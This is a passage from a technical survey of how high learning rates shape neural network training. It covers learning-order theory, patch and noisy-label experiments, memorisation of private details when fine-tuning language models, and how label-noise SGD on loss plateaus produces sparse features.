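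To show that this leads to errors, Li, Wei and Ma compare an input x₁ with its mirror image −x₁, which has the opposite label. The difference between the network's outputs, h(x₁) − h(−x₁), is approximately 2a·x₁. If a·x₁ and w*·x₁ have opposite signs, the network gives the higher output to the input with the negative label, so it must misclassify at least one of the two. This happens for a constant share of inputs, however large d is.

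### The two theorems and a numerical example

The high-rate run's test error is at most O(pκ log(1/ε₁)) with probability at least 0.99. The low-rate run's test error is at least Ω(p) with high probability, provided that η₂ is smaller than η₁ by some fixed power of d. O and Ω omit constant factors that don't depend on the sizes. Ignoring the logarithm, the ratio of the high-rate error to the low-rate error is at most of order κ.

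If κ = 0.1, d = 1,000 and N = 100,000, then p = 0.005, so the low-rate network has about 500 examples to learn a pattern in 1,000 dimensions from. If q = 0.2, the high-rate network has 80,000 examples.

A simple linear classifier roughly illustrates the difference. It multiplies each training input x₁ by its label, adds up the results and uses the sum to estimate the direction w*. With 500 examples, it misclassifies about 3% of new P inputs, and with 80,000 it makes practically no mistakes. But only 0.5% of test inputs lack Q, so a 3% error on them adds 0.015 percentage points to the overall test error. On CIFAR-10, the gap between the high-rate and low-rate networks was more than five percentage points. The theorem shows that learning order can affect generalisation, but it doesn't predict a gap of that size.

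The formal bounds are also uninformative at these sizes. The theorem for the high-rate run requires ε₁ to lie between d^(−c), with c below 1/16, and κ²p²q³. With κ = 0.1, no value of ε₁ satisfies both limits unless d is greater than 10¹⁰⁰. Even then, log(1/ε₁) is more than 15, so if we ignore the hidden constants, the upper bound for the high-rate network is larger than the lower bound for the low-rate one. The upper bound falls below the lower bound only when κ is even smaller.

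This is common in asymptotic proofs, and Li and colleagues note that their parameter choices can be relaxed. The mechanism could operate in much smaller networks, but only experiments can show whether it does.

### The injected noise

The meta-review from NeurIPS (2019), the conference that published the paper by Li and colleagues, calls the problem setting "rather simple" but praises the rigorous insight. One of the three reviewers did not check the mathematics. The other two asked about several assumptions, and the proof suggests some answers.

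One reviewer asked how much the injected Gaussian noise matters. Li and colleagues present it as a simplification of batch noise and leave batch noise itself for future work. But at the width the proof requires, the two kinds of noise would behave very differently. A batch gradient, like the full gradient, changes each unit's weights by at most order η/√m. Weight decay therefore limits the total change to about 1/(λ√m), the same limit that prevents the signal from switching many units. Batch noise alone would leave the activation pattern almost unchanged during the high-rate phase, so nothing would stop the network from learning Q.

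Batch noise also isn't independent across units. Two units with the same activation pattern and output sign receive identical batch noise, and a unit that is off for every training input receives none. Real networks are much narrower than the proof requires, so batch noise may switch their units on and off often enough to matter, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

A variant proposed by Li and colleagues gives some evidence that disturbing the activations helps. It trains at the low rate throughout, adds noise to each unit's weighted input just before the ReLU, and removes the noise later in training. They prove that this gives the same guarantee as the high-rate run. In a single trial on CIFAR-10, it raised the low-rate network's validation accuracy by 4.72 points to 89.65%, less than a point below the high-rate network's.

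The reviewer also asked why the noise has to come before the activation. In a two-layer network, noise added afterwards wouldn't change the activation pattern. The CIFAR-10 result fits the proposed mechanism, but it doesn't show that a high learning rate helps for the same reason, since many kinds of added noise can regularise a network.

### Initial weights, weight decay and the choice of loss

The balance equation matches the scale of the initial weights to the high rate. The low-rate network starts from weights of the same scale, far above its own steady noise level of η₂τ²/(2λ). If it started at that lower level, the balance equation would hold with η₂ in place of η₁. In a wide enough network, the argument that blocks Q would then also apply to the low-rate run, with each stage taking proportionally more steps. So "high" in this theorem means high relative to the initial weights. This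 may be relevant to Das and colleagues' finding that test accuracy at a low rate depended strongly on the initial scale, though they trained with plain SGD, without injected noise.

Another reviewer asked why the analysis needs weight decay. Without it, the balance equation has no solution, because the noise variance grows at every step. The limit r²/λ on the bend also becomes useless as λ approaches zero, since nothing then limits how much signal the units accumulate.

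The same reviewer asked whether the result extends to other losses, such as squared error. The argument for P requires a convex loss with bounded gradients. Squared error is convex, but its gradients grow with the error, so the proof would need an extra step to control them.

### Separate patterns and few P-only examples

In the main proof, one set of units processes P and another processes Q, so learning one pattern can't disturb the activation pattern used for the other. Patterns in real images aren't separated so cleanly. Li and colleagues relax the assumption for a two-layer convolutional network, in which the same filters scan several patches of the input. Each patch has its own random output weights, which keep the updates from different patches almost independent in a wide network. This version still requires Q to be confined to its own part of the input.

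The scarcity of P-only examples matters more. The reviewer who asked about weight decay pointed out that a low-rate network could learn P from the P-only examples if there were enough of them. With N = 100,000 and d = 1,000, the informal 20/20/60 split would provide 20,000 P-only examples, enough for the simple classifier above to make almost no mistakes. The theorem therefore requires inputs without Q to be rare in training, yet the low-rate network's errors occur on exactly those inputs. A large gap in test accuracy would be easier to explain if inputs without Q were more common in the test data than in the training data.

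*Benign Oscillation of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates* (2023) analyses a similar situation with a different mechanism. Its data contain strong and weak features, and oscillation at a high learning rate causes the network to learn the weak ones. A network trained at a low rate doesn't learn them, so it can't generalise to new data that lack the strong features.

The first reviewer also asked how general the phenomenon is across datasets, tasks and optimisers. A proof about one constructed distribution can't establish this. It would help to know whether natural data contain patterns like Q that are common in training and sometimes absent later.

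### Is non-convexity essential?

Li and colleagues consider non-convexity crucial to the learning-order effect. However, examples from Nakkiran and from Beugnot and colleagues show that the learning rate can also matter in convex problems if training stops early.

Early stopping matters in this proof too. The loss is non-convex only because units can switch on and off. The low-rate network's activation pattern hardly changes, so it is effectively minimising a convex loss, as is the high-rate network after its learning rate is cut. With weight decay, such a loss has a single minimum for any fixed activation pattern. Both networks stop at a small positive loss, before weight decay has time to erase the effects of what they learned first. The changing activation pattern explains why the high-rate network learns P before Q, but the theorem doesn't establish whether its advantage would survive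 if both networks kept training.

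## Experiments with planted patches, wrong labels and training text

According to the proof, a network trained at a high learning rate learns a low-variety cue only after the rate drops. Li and colleagues tested this in their patch experiment by planting such a cue in real photographs. Other researchers have tested whether a high rate also holds back memorisation of wrong labels and private text. Image classifiers memorised less at a high rate in experiments from 2018 and 2019, but fine-tuned language models memorised more in experiments from 2025 and 2026.

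### A patch in the middle of the image

The patch sat in the centre of the CIFAR-10 images. Li and colleagues drew one random pattern z for all the classes and a much fainter pattern ζ for each class, then added either z + ζ or z − ζ to images of that class. Averaged over the two signs, the patch is z for every class, so no linear classifier can tell all the classes apart. Like Q in the proof, the patch is therefore hard to fit but easy to generalise.

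Of the 50,000 training images, 10,000 never had a patch. In each epoch, each of the other 40,000 had a 20% chance of appearing as a patch on a blank background, and otherwise appeared as a photograph with a patch. The training data was therefore about 20% photographs alone, 16% patches alone and 64% photographs with patches.

Three networks trained for 60 epochs. The first started at a learning rate of 0.1, which dropped to 0.004 at epoch 30. The second trained at 0.004 throughout. The third also trained at 0.004, but with random noise added before each ReLU until epoch 30. The second network learned to classify patch-only images almost immediately, while the other two learned to do so only after epoch 30, as the theory predicts.

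The table gives validation accuracy, including two control experiments without patches.

| Learning rate | Trained with patches, tested with patches | Trained with patches, tested on clean images | Trained on 10,000 clean images | Trained on 50,000 clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, then 0.004 | 95.35% | 87.61% | 76% | 90% |
| 0.004 | 92.83% | 69.89% | 65% | 83% |
| 0.004 with noise | 94.43% | 81.36% | – | – |

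The high rate does better even without patches, by 11 points with 10,000 images and by 7 with 50,000, so the patch can explain only part of its 17.7-point lead on clean images. Both networks trained on the same photographs, but the low-rate network seems to have learned little from those with a patch. Its 69.89% is about a quarter of the way from its score with 10,000 clean images to its score with 50,000, while the high-rate network's 87.61% is more than four-fifths of the way between its own two scores.

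On test images with patches mixed in, as in training, the gap was only 2.5 points. Most of the harm appears when the cue is absent, which matches the theorem, where the low-rate network fails on inputs without Q. Li and colleagues also tuned the strength of the patch to keep both networks from ignoring it or both from relying on it too much. The experiment shows that a low-variety cue can have this effect in a real network, but not that ordinary photographs contain such cues.

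The network with added noise is the best evidence that disturbing the activations can change the learning order. It never trained at a high rate, yet it learned the patch only after the noise stopped. On clean images, it finished 11.5 points above the low-rate network without noise and 6 points below the high-rate network.

The 4.72-point gain from activation noise on ordinary CIFAR-10 is harder to interpret. The noise started with a standard deviation of 0.2 and shrank by 0.5% at every iteration. If an iteration means one batch of 128 images, the noise shrank by 86% in each epoch and was almost gone long before the first learning-rate cut at epoch 60. A brief burst of noise would then have closed most of the gap between the low and high learning rates. All the images and channels in a batch also shared one noise pattern, whereas the proof uses independent noise for each unit.

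### Patterns learned after the cut

In *How Does Learning Rate Decay Help Modern Neural Networks?*, You, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a WideResNet on ten classes of artificial images, each essentially a single colour. Half the images had one of 10 colours belonging to their class. The other half had one of 100 and reached the network through separate input channels. The network quickly learned the 10-colour patterns at the high initial learning rate. When the rate dropped, accuracy rose mainly on the 100-colour patterns.

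This seems to contradict the patch experiment. You and colleagues measure complexity by variety, so a choice among 10 equally likely colours has a complexity of log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, and a choice among 100 has 6.6 bits. By this measure the patch is simpler than the photographs, yet the high-rate network learned the photographs first. The difference between "easy to fit" and "easy to generalise" probably resolves the conflict. Separating ten classes of 100 colours each should require a far more intricate boundary than separating ten classes of 10, so the more varied patterns were also harder to fit. In both experiments, the pattern that needed the more intricate boundary was the one the high-rate network learned later.

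On these data, learning order alone made little difference to the final result. A network trained at a constant low rate did about as well as one trained with annealing. The high initial rate helped only after You and colleagues added 10% noisy data, when it led the network to fit less of the noise and be more accurate on the 100-colour patterns. This is consistent with the proof, where learning Q first does harm because it removes most of the gradient for P on examples that carry both. No image in the colour dataset carries both kinds of pattern, so learning one kind can't remove the gradient for the other in this way.

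You et al. ran an indirect test on natural images. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, cutting the learning rate twice, and saved the network at the end of each of the three stages. They then reused the saved networks on four other image collections. For each stage after the first, they divided the gain in accuracy on the new collection by the gain on ImageNet. With the network's features frozen, this ratio was 0.38 in the second stage and 0.33 in the third for a collection of bird species, and 0.02 and −0.06 for sketches.

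The ratio fell between these two stages in all eight comparisons, though two of the drops were no larger than 0.02. You et al. take this as a sign that the network learns more complex and less transferable patterns after each cut in the learning rate. But the test doesn't include a network trained at a constant rate, so it can't rule out that features learned late in training transfer less well regardless of the rate.

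Their account also implies that staying at the high rate has no further benefit once the loss has levelled off. When they cut the rate automatically at that point, training on ImageNet took 81 epochs instead of 90 and reached 75.91% accuracy instead of 75.80%.

In full-batch training on CIFAR-10, annealing the learning rate brought almost no benefit. This is consistent with gradient noise being what delays the learning of complex patterns. However, these runs used only rates low enough to avoid divergence, so they may not have included a high-rate phase. Kaichao You and colleagues argued that full-batch training of modern networks must either converge or diverge, but Cohen and colleagues' later work on the edge of stability contradicts that.

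### Wrong labels

To fit a wrong label, a network has to make an exception for one image, and it usually does so late in training. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020), Liu, Razavian and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 after changing 40% of the labels at random. The network at first predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images, but later switched to the wrong labels.

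Liu and colleagues proved that a linear classifier also learns from the correct labels before it fits the wrong ones. Early on, all examples have gradients of similar size, so the correctly labelled majority determines the direction of the updates. Once the classifier fits those examples, their gradients shrink and the mislabelled examples dominate the updates. The early phase lasts at least on the order of 1/η steps, where η is the learning rate.

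That time scale suggests that a higher learning rate should make a network memorise wrong labels sooner. Tanaka, Ikami and colleagues (2018), in *Joint Optimization Framework for Learning with Noisy Labels*, had found the opposite in deep networks. They gave a share of the CIFAR-10 training images random labels and trained a residual network with SGD for 120 epochs, at a rate of either 0.2 or 0.02. Test accuracy stayed high to the end at 0.2, but at 0.02 it rose early and then gradually fell as the network fitted the wrong labels.

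The high learning rate protected against fitting wrong labels only while it was in use. Tanaka and colleagues trained a network for 600 epochs, starting at a rate of 0.2 and dividing it by 10 after epochs 200 and 400. By the end, the network fitted the labels it was given even when they had randomised 90% of them.

In a shorter schedule, with learning-rate cuts after epochs 40 and 80, test accuracy with half the labels randomised began to fall at about the first cut. It dropped from a peak of 85.0% to 55.3% at the end of training, averaged over five trials. With the original labels, it ended at 93.4%, practically its peak. So the cut that gives the high-rate network its late lead on clean data also causes most of the accuracy loss when many labels are wrong.

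Tanaka and colleagues used the high-rate phase to correct wrong labels. During this phase the network often predicts the true class of a mislabelled image, so they replaced the given labels with the network's averaged predictions and trained a new network on these labels. When half the original labels were randomised, about 55% were correct, because some random labels matched the true class by chance. Replacing the labels raised this to about 92%, and the new network classified 89.8% of the test images correctly. The best learning rate for correcting the labels rose from 0.01 with no random labels to 0.12 with 90% random labels.

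A high rate may only hold the network in its early phase. The low-rate network also had high test accuracy for a time, and Tanaka and colleagues didn't compare the two at equal training loss. Stopping the low-rate network when its test accuracy peaked might have protected it from the wrong labels just as well.

### Private details and worked solutions

The newer experiments use fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing language model on a smaller, specialised dataset. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, fine-tuned the openly available model LLaMA-3.1-8B on worked solutions to mathematics problems. After enough training, the model assigned less and less probability to the reference solutions to test problems, but its final answers were still right about as often. They call this state over-memorisation and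 track it with perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which rises as a text becomes less likely under the model.

Over-memorisation began sooner at higher learning rates. At 2 × 10⁻⁴, test perplexity fell at first and then climbed within ten epochs. At 2 × 10⁻⁵, it was still fairly low after ten epochs but reached 16 by epoch 20, about the same level as at the higher rate. Accuracy stayed above 70%. The higher rate may therefore just take the model through the same stages faster.

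Over-memorisation slightly reduced accuracy on less familiar benchmarks and altered prompts. Ruan and colleagues compared the model after 3 and 10 epochs at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 75.6% to 76.4%, but the average on six benchmarks less like the training data fell from 60.2% to 58.1%. When they added short, neutral phrases to the GSM8K prompts, accuracy was 74.1% after 3 epochs and 72.4% after 10. Both models trained at the same rate, so these drops come from longer training.

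Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, more carefully separated the effect of the learning rate from that of the amount of training. They fine-tuned Pythia models, a family of open language models, on student essays, invented job applications and medical case reports. The essays contained personal details such as names and phone numbers. Each medical case had a made-up patient identifier, such as ZYRA-4927. After training, they gave the model the identifier without the case and measured the probability it assigned to the correct diagnosis, which it could link to the identifier only through memorization.

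This is related to verbatim memorisation, but they mainly measured how well a score separates private details in the training data from similar details the model has never seen, on a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect separation. Their simplest score is the probability the model gives to the detail. Another compares the detail's log-probability with that under a reference model, trained in the same way on the other half of the data, to cancel out what both models learned.

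The learning rates ranged from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁴, and each run stopped at its lowest validation loss. Memorisation, averaged over the scores, rose with the rate in 14 of 15 series, but the size of the rise depended heavily on the score. On the medical cases, separation by probability rose from about 0.3 at the lowest rate to 0.8 at the highest, while separation relative to the reference model stayed near 0.65. On the essays, separation relative to the reference model rose from about 0.45 to 0.6. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues explain that a higher rate makes a model more confident about everything it trains on, and that the reference model cancels much of this effect.

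Longer training doesn't explain the rise in memorisation. On the essays, the smallest model memorised least at the lowest learning rate, even though it took nine or ten epochs to reach its lowest validation loss at that rate, compared with three to five at higher rates.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also compared runs at equal training loss. On the medical cases, models trained at a lower learning rate leaked less at every loss level, as measured by the probability score. The gap between the lowest and highest rates was still 0.3 to 0.4 when training loss was close to zero in all the runs. On the reference-based score, the gap was about 0.1 for a model with 160 million parameters and about 0.05 for one with 70 million.

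Another test updated the model after each medical case instead of averaging the gradient over 16 cases. The model memorised as much in a single pass as in seventy epochs of ordinary training at the same learning rate. On the essays, where the private details are a few words in a long document, it memorised less in a single pass than in ordinary training.

The most striking contrast comes from a single pair of runs on a mixture of 2,000 job applications and 20 medical cases. After 24 epochs, the standard run made the diagnoses about 4,400 times as likely as its reference model did. A run with a low learning rate stayed at chance through 129 epochs.

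Ustaomeroglu and colleagues guess that a larger step imprints more of an example before updates from other examples wash it out, but they haven't tested this. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, provide some evidence that other updates do have this effect. They estimated how updates at successive points in Pythia's original training affect texts that the finished model can reproduce word for word. For texts that occur more than five times in the training data, updates from other data tended to undo the memorisation. For rarer memorised texts, they had little such effect on average.

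A patient's diagnosis occurs in only one record, so it may be more like the rarer texts, which would weaken the guess. A higher learning rate also enlarges the later updates that erase what the model learned from that record. The guess therefore needs a further reason why a higher rate would increase learning from the record more than it increases forgetting.

### What could reconcile the results

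Different meanings of "memorisation" explain some of the disagreement. A patch is a real regularity shared by thousands of images, and a network can learn it later without memorising less of anything else. But wrong labels and private details are both arbitrary facts that a network has to store one at a time, and the results for those two are still opposite. The experiments also differ in several other ways.

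| Experiment | What the network can memorise | Starting weights | Basis of comparison | Effect of a higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanaka and colleagues | Wrong labels | Random | Equal epochs | Less, until the rate drops |
| Li and colleagues | A low-variety patch | Random | Equal epochs | Later, with less harm on clean images |
| You and colleagues | Noisy data | Random | Equal epochs | Less |
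| Ruan and colleagues | Worked solutions | Pretrained | Equal epochs | Sooner |
| Ustaomeroglu and colleagues | Private details | Pretrained | Lowest validation loss, or equal training loss | More |

The most directly supported explanation is that a high rate blocks memorisation only while it is too high for the network to fit its training data. In one run by Tanaka and colleagues, the network fitted the wrong labels only after the rate fell. The medical runs in the private-text study reached a training loss near zero at all the rates compared, so none of those rates was too high for the network to fit the data. This explanation is only partly tested. A fuller test would use one network and one dataset, with several rates on each side of the point where the training loss stops reaching zero. The explanation also can't account for the patch experiment, where the gap on clean images remained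 after both networks had trained at the same low rate for 30 epochs.

Unequal amounts of training could account for the results of Ruan and colleagues, since the lower rate took longer to reach a similar perplexity. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested this explanation on their own data and found that it did not account for the gap in the probability score. The gap was smaller on the reference-based score. For wrong labels, comparing at equal epochs probably understates how much a high rate protects the network, if the early phase does shorten as the rate rises.

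The direction of the results correlates perfectly with the starting weights, but none of these experiments varies those weights while keeping the data fixed. A pretrained model has already learned many of the broad patterns that a high learning rate would let it learn first. On most of the medical datasets, validation loss was lowest after a single epoch at every rate up to 10⁻⁴. Held-out loss also worsened as the rate rose, so the higher rates in these runs didn't produce the benefit that learning order is supposed to explain.

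Tanaka and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained image network on a million clothing photographs, about 38% of them wrongly labeled. With ordinary training, test accuracy fell from a peak of 69.15% to 66.76% by the end, but they didn't compare this run with one at a different learning rate.

The choice of optimiser is another untested explanation. The image experiments used SGD, but language models are usually trained with Adam or a variant of it, which divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. Eichin and colleagues point out that an example therefore has a large influence when its gradient is large relative to recent ones. A rare private detail might then have more influence under Adam than under SGD. The division also means that a learning rate of 0.2 in SGD can't be compared directly with one of 10⁻⁴ in Adam, so a "high" rate in one set of experiments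 may not correspond to a "high" rate in the other.

Wrong labels may also conflict more with the rest of the data than private details do. A wrong label contradicts the labels of similar images, whereas a model can use an unusual identifier to store a diagnosis with little effect on what else it has learned.

An experiment by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues bears on this indirectly. They trained models to produce a number for each job applicant, which a hidden rule calculated from other facts in the application. When the rule was easy, the models learned it and had memorised almost nothing by the point of lowest validation loss. When it was too hard, they began to memorise each applicant's number. Varying both the learning rate and the rule's difficulty would test whether a high rate suppresses memorisation only when the model has a broader pattern to learn instead.

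## How noise on a loss plateau produces sparse features

At a high learning rate, the training loss often levels off long before the network fits its training data, and it stays on this loss plateau, roughly constant, until the rate drops. You et al. found no benefit in keeping the rate high once the loss had levelled off, but Andriushchenko et al. found a large one. In their ResNet-18 runs on CIFAR-10, the learning rate dropped only once, and a longer plateau before the drop gave a better network. The two results may not conflict, since You et al. shortened training by only a tenth.

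The network must have been changing while the training loss stayed flat. Andriushchenko and colleagues propose that gradient noise was slowly switching off unnecessary features.

### Why the loss stalls

Bouncing can sustain itself over a range of learning rates when the loss isn't quadratic, because the curvature then changes from place to place. Take a model with one weight θ that predicts θ²x when the right answer is x. For x = 1, the loss is ¼(1 − θ²)² and the update is

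θ ← θ + ηθ(1 − θ²)

The curvature at the minimum θ = 1 is 2, so gradient descent can settle there only if the learning rate η is below 1. At η = 1.2, the weight eventually alternates between 0.73 and 1.14, and the loss between 0.054 and 0.022. The oscillations stop growing because the loss curve flattens toward θ = 0, which makes the gradient on that side weaker than it would be on a quadratic.

Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that SGD behaves the same way in this model when x varies at random. The weight eventually crosses the minimum at every step, and the loss stays between two positive levels. The proof applies only when the largest input exceeds the smallest by at most about 12%. For real networks they rely on observation. In some cases they found no single learning rate that produced a plateau, so they had to raise the rate gradually.

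### SGD as full-batch descent with noisy labels

A plateau matters because it keeps the gradient noise alive. For squared error, an exact identity shows why. Let rᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ be the network's error on example i, so that the training loss is L = (1/2n) Σ rᵢ². If SGD draws the single example k, it changes the weights by

−η rₖ ∇f(xₖ)

Full-batch descent on labels with added noise, yᵢ + ξᵢ, would change them by

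−(η/n) Σ (rᵢ − ξᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)

The two updates are identical if ξᵢ = rᵢ for every example except k, and ξₖ = −(n − 1)rₖ. The other examples then have labels equal to the network's current outputs, so they contribute no gradient. The error on example k becomes n times its true size, which cancels the 1/n in front of the sum.

Because k is random, each ξᵢ has a mean of zero. Its variance is (n − 1)rᵢ², which averages 2(n − 1)L over all the examples, so the average variance of the label noise is proportional to the loss. At a low learning rate, the noise fades as the network fits the data, but on a plateau it does not fade. The analysis is similar for larger batches, with η divided by the batch size.

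Andriushchenko and colleagues then simplify. They treat the loss on the plateau as a constant level δ and the label noise as equally strong and independent for every example. In reality, the noise is stronger for examples with larger errors, and a single random draw determines all of it. Their simplified model is a stochastic differential equation, which describes the weights as moving continuously under a steady push and random kicks:

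dw = −∇L(w) dt + √(ηδ) J(w)ᵀ dB

Time t advances by η per training step. B is a set of n independent Brownian motions, each changing by a Gaussian amount with variance dt over a short time dt. J is the network's Jacobian, a matrix whose i-th row is ∇f(xᵢ). The noise on each weight is therefore proportional to that weight's influence on the outputs for the training examples.

To check the model, Andriushchenko and colleagues simulated the equation in very small steps for their smaller networks. The features simplified in a similar way to those under SGD, but not when the noise term was removed. They chose the constant that links δ to the loss separately for each network to match the SGD run, so the simulations support the form of the noise but don't test whether the model can predict its strength.

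### Why this kind of noise shrinks weights

Suppose that a single weight v receives no gradient, only noise in proportion to its own size:

dv = σv dB

Over a short time dt, this multiplies v by 1 + ε, where ε has mean zero and variance σ²dt. The logarithm of v changes by log(1 + ε) ≈ ε − ε²/2, which averages −σ²dt/2. Adding up these changes gives

v(t) = v(0) exp(−σ²t/2 + σB(t))

B(t) is as likely to be positive as negative, so the median of v falls as exp(−σ²t/2).

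The mean of v doesn't fall. If a coin toss multiplies a weight by 1.5 on heads and by 0.5 on tails, the mean weight stays the same after every toss. But one head and one tail leave 0.75 of the original weight, and ten of each leave 0.056. A few rare runs with many heads keep the mean up, while the typical weight shrinks toward zero.

The noise weakens as the weight shrinks, so a weight near zero tends to stay there, whereas noise of a fixed size would keep moving it away. If the gradient also pushes the weight away from zero at a rate μ, which adds μv dt to the equation, the typical weight changes as exp((μ − σ²/2)t). It grows only if μ is greater than σ²/2, and shrinks toward zero if μ is smaller.

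### Diagonal linear networks

Diagonal linear networks are the simplest networks in which this shrinkage selects features. The prediction is Σ uⱼvⱼxⱼ, so the network is a linear model with weight βⱼ = uⱼvⱼ on input feature j, but its loss isn't convex in u and v. With more features than examples, many choices of β fit the training data perfectly, and the sparsest is the one with the fewest nonzero weights. The output's gradient with respect to uⱼ is vⱼxⱼ, so the noise on uⱼ is proportional to vⱼ, and vice versa.

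Pillaud-Vivien, Reygner and Flammarion (2022), in *Label noise (stochastic) gradient descent implicitly solves the Lasso for quadratic parametrisation*, analyse the version in which uⱼ and vⱼ are the same number θⱼ, so that βⱼ = θⱼ². The noise on θⱼ is then proportional to θⱼ itself, with σ² = ηδhⱼ, where hⱼ is the mean square of feature j in the training data. By the calculation above, the noise lowers log θⱼ at a rate of ηδhⱼ/2, and log βⱼ at twice that rate. Together with the gradient, this pushes the model toward a minimum of

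mean squared error + ηδ Σ hⱼβⱼ

This is a weighted Lasso, a standard method for finding sparse solutions. It penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets many of the weights to exactly zero. The learning rate and noise level together determine the penalty's strength, even though the loss has no explicit penalty term.

Under certain conditions, the weights on irrelevant features decay exponentially to zero, and the others fluctuate around their Lasso values by an amount of order √(ηδ). Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that cutting the learning rate later removes these fluctuations and leaves the sparsest solution. The proof requires a sparse solution with no negative weights, and irrelevant features that don't overlap too much with the relevant ones. The noise must also be moderate. With Gaussian inputs, ηδ must be less than roughly twice the smallest nonzero weight. If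 ηδ is more than roughly twice the largest weight, every weight goes to zero.

The penalty also favours some features over others. Suppose there is one training example with two features, whose values are 1 and 2, and a label of 2. The model can fit it with a weight of 2 on the first feature or a weight of 1 on the second. Both solutions are equally sparse, but their penalties are 1 × 2 = 2 and 4 × 1 = 4. The noise therefore pushes the model toward the weaker feature, because it shrinks the weight on the stronger one four times as fast.

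Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues tested their theory with 40 examples and 100 features, of which 4 were relevant. Ordinary SGD and full-batch descent both failed to find the sparse solution, but adding random noise to the labels at every step let both find it, up to small fluctuations. Ordinary SGD failed because its own noise faded too soon. A loss plateau can keep this noise going, as Andriushchenko and colleagues saw with 80 examples and 200 features, of which 20 were relevant. At a large learning rate, the training loss levelled off at about 0.03 while the number of nonzero weights kept falling. They compared lowering the rate after 10%, 30% or 50% of training, and test loss was lower the later they did so.

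In *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues (2026) derive the form of the noise instead of assuming it. As the number of weights grows, SGD at a fixed learning rate follows an equation whose noise is √(2R) times the Jacobian of the map from the network's weights to β, where R is the current expected loss. At high learning rates, this equation tracked simulated SGD more closely than the usual small-step approximation did. The theory assumes uncorrelated Gaussian inputs and a new example at every step, so it doesn't cover training that passes repeatedly over a small dataset.

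They also prove, for a simple target, that the loss falls exponentially to zero if the learning rate is below a fixed threshold. The noise then fades too, so noise that rises and falls with the loss doesn't guarantee sparsity by itself. The loss must also stay high long enough for the shrinkage to work.

### Large steps without noise

Bouncing alone was not enough to produce sparse solutions in *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (Even, Pesme and colleagues, 2023), which compared SGD with full-batch descent on a problem with 20 examples and 30 features, 3 of them relevant. Raising the learning rate improved SGD's test loss but worsened that of full-batch descent, which did not find a sparse solution at high rates. Both effects on test loss were strongest just below the rate at which training diverges.

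A line of algebra goes far toward explaining this. Let z be η times the gradient of the loss with respect to βⱼ. One step changes uⱼ to uⱼ − zvⱼ and vⱼ to vⱼ − zuⱼ, so that

uⱼ² − vⱼ² becomes (1 − z²)(uⱼ² − vⱼ²)

With infinitesimal steps, this difference stays at its initial value, which depends on how large the weights were at the start. Small initial weights lead to sparse solutions, and large ones lead to solutions spread over many features. Larger steps shrink the difference, as if the network had started from smaller weights, so they should favour sparsity.

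But the shrinkage has to be even across features, because training penalises a feature's weight more heavily when its shrinkage is stronger. With Gaussian inputs, the full-batch gradient at the start is roughly proportional to the true weights, so z² is large only for the relevant features, and full-batch descent penalises most heavily the features it should keep. SGD penalises all features evenly because the gradient on a single random example is, on average, about equally large for each.

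Andriushchenko and colleagues also found that full-batch descent on a diagonal network could reach a plateau without becoming nearly as sparse or improving its test loss. *Mind the Drift* (Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) identifies a second effect of large steps, which depends on the gradient's sign as well as its size. This effect builds up while successive gradients point the same way and mostly cancels once they alternate. It can offset the penalty on relevant features, so the harm isn't inevitable.

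Their example has one sparse solution, with sharpness 6.2, and one dense solution, with sharpness 4.4. At a learning rate η of 0.3, the stability limit 2/η is 6.7, and full-batch gradient descent settled close to the sparse solution. At 0.4, the limit is 5, so the sparse solution is no longer stable. The run oscillated and put more weight on the dense solution.

Noise doesn't guarantee a sparse solution either. In a harder problem with 48 examples, 768 features and 4 relevant ones, Sanyal and colleagues trained at a learning rate of 0.35 and later lowered it to 0.05. Both SGD and full-batch descent recovered the sparse solution poorly. So the benefit Even and colleagues found for SGD depends on the problem, even within this simple class of networks.

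### From diagonal networks to deep ones

In a general network, the noise on a weight is proportional to the length of that weight's column in the Jacobian, which measures how much the weight affects the network's outputs across the training set. Andriushchenko and colleagues conjecture that the noise shrinks these columns, while the gradient preserves the ones the network needs to fit the data. They don't prove it. A column's length can depend on many other weights, so the calculation for a single weight doesn't carry over directly.

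In a two-layer ReLU network, a unit's weights affect the output only for inputs that activate it, so the Jacobian columns for those weights are short if few training inputs switch the unit on. If the conjecture holds, the noise should therefore leave the network with units that each respond to few inputs. The units that the network needs should also align, so that several of them compute the same feature.

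Andriushchenko and colleagues measure both changes with a feature sparsity coefficient, the average share of a layer's units that are active for an input, counting units as one if their activations correlate at 0.95 or above. A lower value means sparser features. They trained a DenseNet, another image network, on three image collections without weight decay. In its last block, the coefficient was typically 50–60% at low learning rates and 10–20% at high ones, and it kept falling until the learning rate dropped. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, test error in the basic setup was 60% at a low rate and 35% at a high one.

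In a smaller experiment, a network with two units in each hidden layer labelled 50 examples, and a network with ten units in each layer learned from them. Runs with longer plateaus had sparser features and lower test loss. Slower fitting of the training data can't explain that difference, because all the runs reached a training loss of 0.001.

Too much noise does harm here as well. In another experiment, a network with 100 hidden units had to fit a curve through 12 points. Training for a long time at a high learning rate and then lowering it produced a function with only a few straight segments. At a still higher rate, the network remained too simple to fit all the points, even after the rate came down.

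Sparsity and generalisation tend to improve together in these results, but this doesn't establish that one causes the other, and Andriushchenko and colleagues leave that question open for natural data. A direct test would change the sparsity of a network's features while keeping its learning rate and training loss fixed.

### Collapse toward a smaller network

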